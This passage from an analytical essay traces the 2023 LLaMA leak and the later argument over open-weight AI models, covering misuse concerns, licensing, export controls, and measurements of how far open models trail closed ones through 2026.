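Meta had restricted LLaMA partly to prevent misuse, so the ethics of ignoring the license also depended on how dangerous the model was. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish warned of "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called releasing such models a terrible idea, according to *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*, a copy of The Verge's article. CyberScoop thought fine-tuning LLaMA for harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill, but that using it for spam or disinformation was "eminently possible". In June, two US senators sent Mark Zuckerberg a longer list of possible misuses, including fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed the risk before releasing the model. Senator Hawley's office reproduces the list in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023).

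The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied in the same Verge article that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time and that there were no documented cases. This was reasonable in March 2023 but provisional, because capable models that anyone could run at home had barely existed until then, and victims of a phishing email can't usually tell whether a model wrote it.

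One early example of bad output from LLaMA may not have resulted from the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the model into a chatbot called BasedGPT, and people prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega said that the copy was a legitimate download, which would mean that Meta's approval process had not prevented this.

Sernau thought restrictions had become pointless. He wrote in the memo that open source had "obviated" the problem of responsible release rather than solved it, because websites were already full of unrestricted image models and text models would soon follow. Anyone with an unsanctioned purpose could use one of those. At the time, this was truer of images than of text. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public, so in March 2023 the leaked copy had no equally good public substitute.

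On LWN, ekj welcomed free models as a check on companies that refuse to discuss anything controversial, since users could leave for an uncensored alternative. roc answered that expressing controversial opinions was very different from helping people make poison or hack the world's computers, and disliked the idea of having no guardrails at all. A model that anyone can change provides the uncensored alternative ekj wanted, but it also lets people remove the guardrails roc wanted to keep.

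Supporters of access could point to a small success. In the first days after the leak, people on Twitter tried LLaMA and decided it was bad. Presser traced the problem to Meta's sample code, which made the model's choice of words too random and did nothing to stop it from repeating itself. Presser thought the largest LLaMA came close to OpenAI's GPT-3 with different settings, and other people could use the fix within days. An approved researcher might have found the problem too, but thousands of people were now looking. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reports that advocates of open research also hoped the leak would push developers to establish safeguards.

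Presser expected the benefits of such models to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one, but gave no calculation for that figure. Presser told The Verge that using a language model for evil takes talent and time, and that bad actors tend to have neither. But in the same answer, Presser described a model that could telephone grandmothers all day and trick them out of their bank details, which would save a scammer most of the time and remove the need for some of the talent. Presser also recalled that people had called GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, dangerous in 2019, and that nobody worried about it four years later. Presser did not think this would hold for every future model. Asked whether random people should experiment with nuclear weapons in their basements, Presser answered, "No, but we're not there yet". The llama-dl page includes the caveat that such models might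 become dangerous at some point in the next ten years.

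## Has the claim held up in the argument over open-weight models?

By 2026 hardly anyone needed the first LLaMA, but people were still drawing lessons from its leak. Both sides of the argument over open-weight models accept Sernau's observation that a license does little to hold back somebody who already has the weights. Some conclude that developers may as well publish their models, while others think the decision to publish matters most because nobody can undo it.

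Sernau also claimed that open models would catch up with closed ones and that Google and OpenAI had no moat. People often confuse these claims with his claim about licenses, but any of the three could be true without the others. Hobbyists could have ignored Meta's license for years without building anything as good as ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have kept most of its customers even if they had.

### The case for publishing

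Sernau himself argued for openness. In the text that Patel and Ahmad published, he calls Google and OpenAI's tight control over how people use their models "a fiction", because people could turn to free models. He also thought tight control made the free models more attractive, and he wanted Google to get what Meta had got by accident, "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

The leak doesn't support the word "fiction". Meta lost control of LLaMA because it sent the weights to outside researchers and relied on their promises. OpenAI controlled ChatGPT by keeping the weights on its own servers, and the LLaMA leak doesn't show that this fails. OpenAI's restrictions become pointless only when a free model is just as good for the purpose they forbid. In 2026, free models were still behind at hacking. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight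 model scored where closed models had half a year earlier. A closed lab that refuses to help hackers therefore delays them, and half a year gives people useful time to patch software.

In February 2025, Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, wrote about the memo. *We Have No Moat* (Zemlin, 2025) quotes the memo's opening, but not its passage on licenses, and argues that developers will find it very hard to keep any AI advance to themselves. Its main example is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face released an open version a day later, and Zemlin concluded that the closed labs' head start had shrunk to 24 hours. But Zemlin also called the copy "not yet comparable", and Hugging Face had rebuilt the software that directs a model, which takes much less time than training a new model.

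The Linux Foundation made a more careful case in July 2026 in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*. It concedes that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control" and that modified versions can be hard to trace. It still opposes closing the ecosystem, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It cites an incident at Hugging Face, whose staff could not use closed models to respond to a cyberattack and relied on open ones.

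This is one incident, but it is a good argument for giving defenders access. It is weaker as an argument for giving everyone access, because a closed lab could vet security teams and let them use a less restricted model. Vetting failed with LLaMA because approved applicants received the weights. A security team that uses a model on the lab's servers has no weights to leak, though it must trust the lab to approve it in time.

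### The case for restricting release

The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish had drawn the opposite conclusion when LLaMA leaked. On this view, a license will not deter someone planning a fraud, so a developer has to prevent misuse before publishing the weights. Khawam (2026) makes a related legal argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Developers lose control once they publish weights, and export controls can still help only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

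The starting point is sound, and the Linux Foundation accepts it. It relies only on the claim in the memo's full heading, because a few people can do a lot of harm if licenses constrain them poorly. Sernau's remark that control is a fiction is closer to the shortened version, "Individuals are not constrained by licenses". If restrictions stop most people and miss a few, they still provide some control.

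License terms may also constrain more individuals now than they did in 2023, because the best open-weight models are now too large to run on a laptop. Sernau wrote that anyone could experiment with "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop", and the smallest LLaMA did run on one. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, which take up 816 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Meta showed it running at home on two linked Mac Studio desktops with about a terabyte of memory between them. Some hobbyists will buy those, but most people will pay a hosting company to run the model, and a company with lawyers is likely to follow the license. The terms then reach individuals through a corporation, much as Meta's takedown notices reached them through GitHub. A determined criminal can still rent bare hardware and run the model without disclosing its purpose.

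It is harder to conclude that withholding a model prevents misuse. Withholding a model denies a dangerous ability to nearly everyone for a while if no comparable model is available, but achieves very little if one is already on the internet. A government can also give orders only to developers within its reach, and the strongest open-weight models in 2026 came from China. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter warning that "premature restrictions" would push users toward Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Nvidia sells chips to people who run models and Meta publishes models, so they were not neutral, but the problem they described is real.

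A government could instead try to ban the use of foreign models, but it would then face the problem Sernau described for Meta, that going after individuals is impractical. Constantin's *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called a ban on Chinese models "not an effective solution". Anthropic, which does not release the weights of its Claude models, also opposed blanket bans that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In November, Meyers's *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) was still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

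American testing policy fits poorly with the case for restricting open-weight models. Xinhua, China's official news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the White House showed AI companies a framework on 4 August for voluntary government testing before release. It covered closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and left out American open-weight models. If the worry is that nobody can recall published weights, this is backwards, since the developer of a closed model can still change it or switch it off. The exemption makes more sense if officials thought open-weight models were too far behind to matter yet. People familiar with the plan said such models might face testing later if their abilities jumped.

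### What happened to the licenses?

Sernau's forecast that "truly open models" would replace the leaked weights has held up well, and individuals can now get a capable model without breaking anyone's license terms. Meta moved first with Llama 2 in July 2023, which allowed commercial use without a special license except by companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT license, which allows almost anything. In August 2025 OpenAI published open-weight models under Apache 2.0, and Willison, who had discussed the memo on Latent Space two years earlier, called them "really good".

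These models are "truly open" only in a loose sense. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. This information matters much less for running a model than for rebuilding or auditing it.

Companies remained more cautious than individuals. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that businesses were avoiding models with restrictive terms, even when developers advertised them as open. Sernau's full heading anticipated this difference, since companies were giving up useful models over clauses most hobbyists would never read. Developers who want businesses to adopt their models therefore also have a reason to choose standard licenses.

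Meta's choices in 2026 fit the memo less easily. Sernau had called Meta the "one clear winner" of the LLaMA leak, but when the company launched a new flagship, Muse Spark, in April, it did not release the weights. Fortune (2026) noted that few people would be able to use the model outside Meta's products. Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026) reports that the model is small enough to run on a computer with a single consumer graphics card and has an Apache 2.0 license. Zuckerberg used the launch to call for lower US barriers to open models, according to Geo News' *Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

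Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October under a new Meta license. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license as having "limited commercial terms". According to Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026), developers who adapt the model or build it into their own software pay nothing, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. This threshold can affect a medium-sized hosting business, whereas Llama 2's affected only a few very large companies.

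Sernau had described individuals and corporations responding differently to the same license terms. Meta has now written some of that difference into the license, charging the businesses most likely to pay but not small developers. The license also bars military and critical-infrastructure uses and requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. An individual could probably ignore those terms without anyone noticing, although Meta's legal notice to Heretic that May suggests a well-known project could not count on going unnoticed.

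Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Publishing one model while holding back a stronger one resembles Sernau's advice that Google publish some of its small models. But Meta would have little reason to hold Muse Wonder back if it believed control was a fiction. Meta's early lead among outside developers did not last. In Meta's own comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 85 on a coding test where Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, though Muse Spark Open beat every listed rival at choosing software tools. By December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open as the highest-scoring American open-weight model on one general index.

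### Did open models catch up?

Hassabis disagreed with the memo. He said he expected Google's researchers to produce the next breakthroughs, as they had produced earlier ones, and Roth quotes him as saying, "I would bet on us". Sernau had predicted that open models would "eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance. OpenAI changed it slightly by publishing some weights, but kept its best models closed.

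On 3 December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each major open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model that had reached its score on a general index. The top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

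The figure depends on when someone checks it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day that no better open model appeared. Lags at release have not steadily declined. Llama 3.1, in July 2024, was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Zemlin put the gap at 24 hours at about the time he was celebrating R1. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap is probably larger.

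SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, found a clearer trend in August 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each one. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and an open model matched it after 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5 began the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and an open model passed it after 4.8 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

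Three eras are a small sample for a trend, and matching the model that began an era is easier than matching the current best one. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era. At that rate, they would release almost three more in the 4.8 months that an open model needed to pass Opus 4.5. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

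Other measurements put the gap at several months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figures are probably more accurate, because developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test but can't easily do that for a test they have never seen.

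Sernau was right that outsiders would keep reproducing what closed labs could do, and faster than many people expected. Increasingly, though, those outsiders were well-funded Chinese labs, not hobbyists with $100. Open models have occasionally surpassed closed ones. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, then one of the best closed models, on the tests that SemiAnalysis chose. But open models have not overtaken closed ones for long, so the evidence so far favors Hassabis's side of the argument.

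### Did the closed labs have a moat?

Sernau thought people would not pay for a restricted model when a free one was comparable in quality. SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by August 2026. In September, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60% of the price. If a three-point gap counts as comparable, Sernau's prediction about customers was wrong; otherwise, open models had not caught up and the prediction is still untested.

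Cloutier and colleagues, for example, still preferred Fable for daily work after Kimi K3 beat it on their own tests, partly because Anthropic had built better products around its model and partly because tests are an imperfect guide to real work. Zemlin had predicted in 2025 that value would move from the models to whoever offered the best security and ease of use. He seems to have been roughly right, except that a closed lab was among the main beneficiaries.

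High revenue doesn't prove that Anthropic has a moat, since a moat has to last. A lead of a few months disappears if a lab stops releasing better models, and cheap competitors can reduce profits well before customers leave. Open models also have many users. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in August 2026, twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. The comparison uses figures from different dates and leaves out people using ChatGPT directly, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers will accept only the best model.
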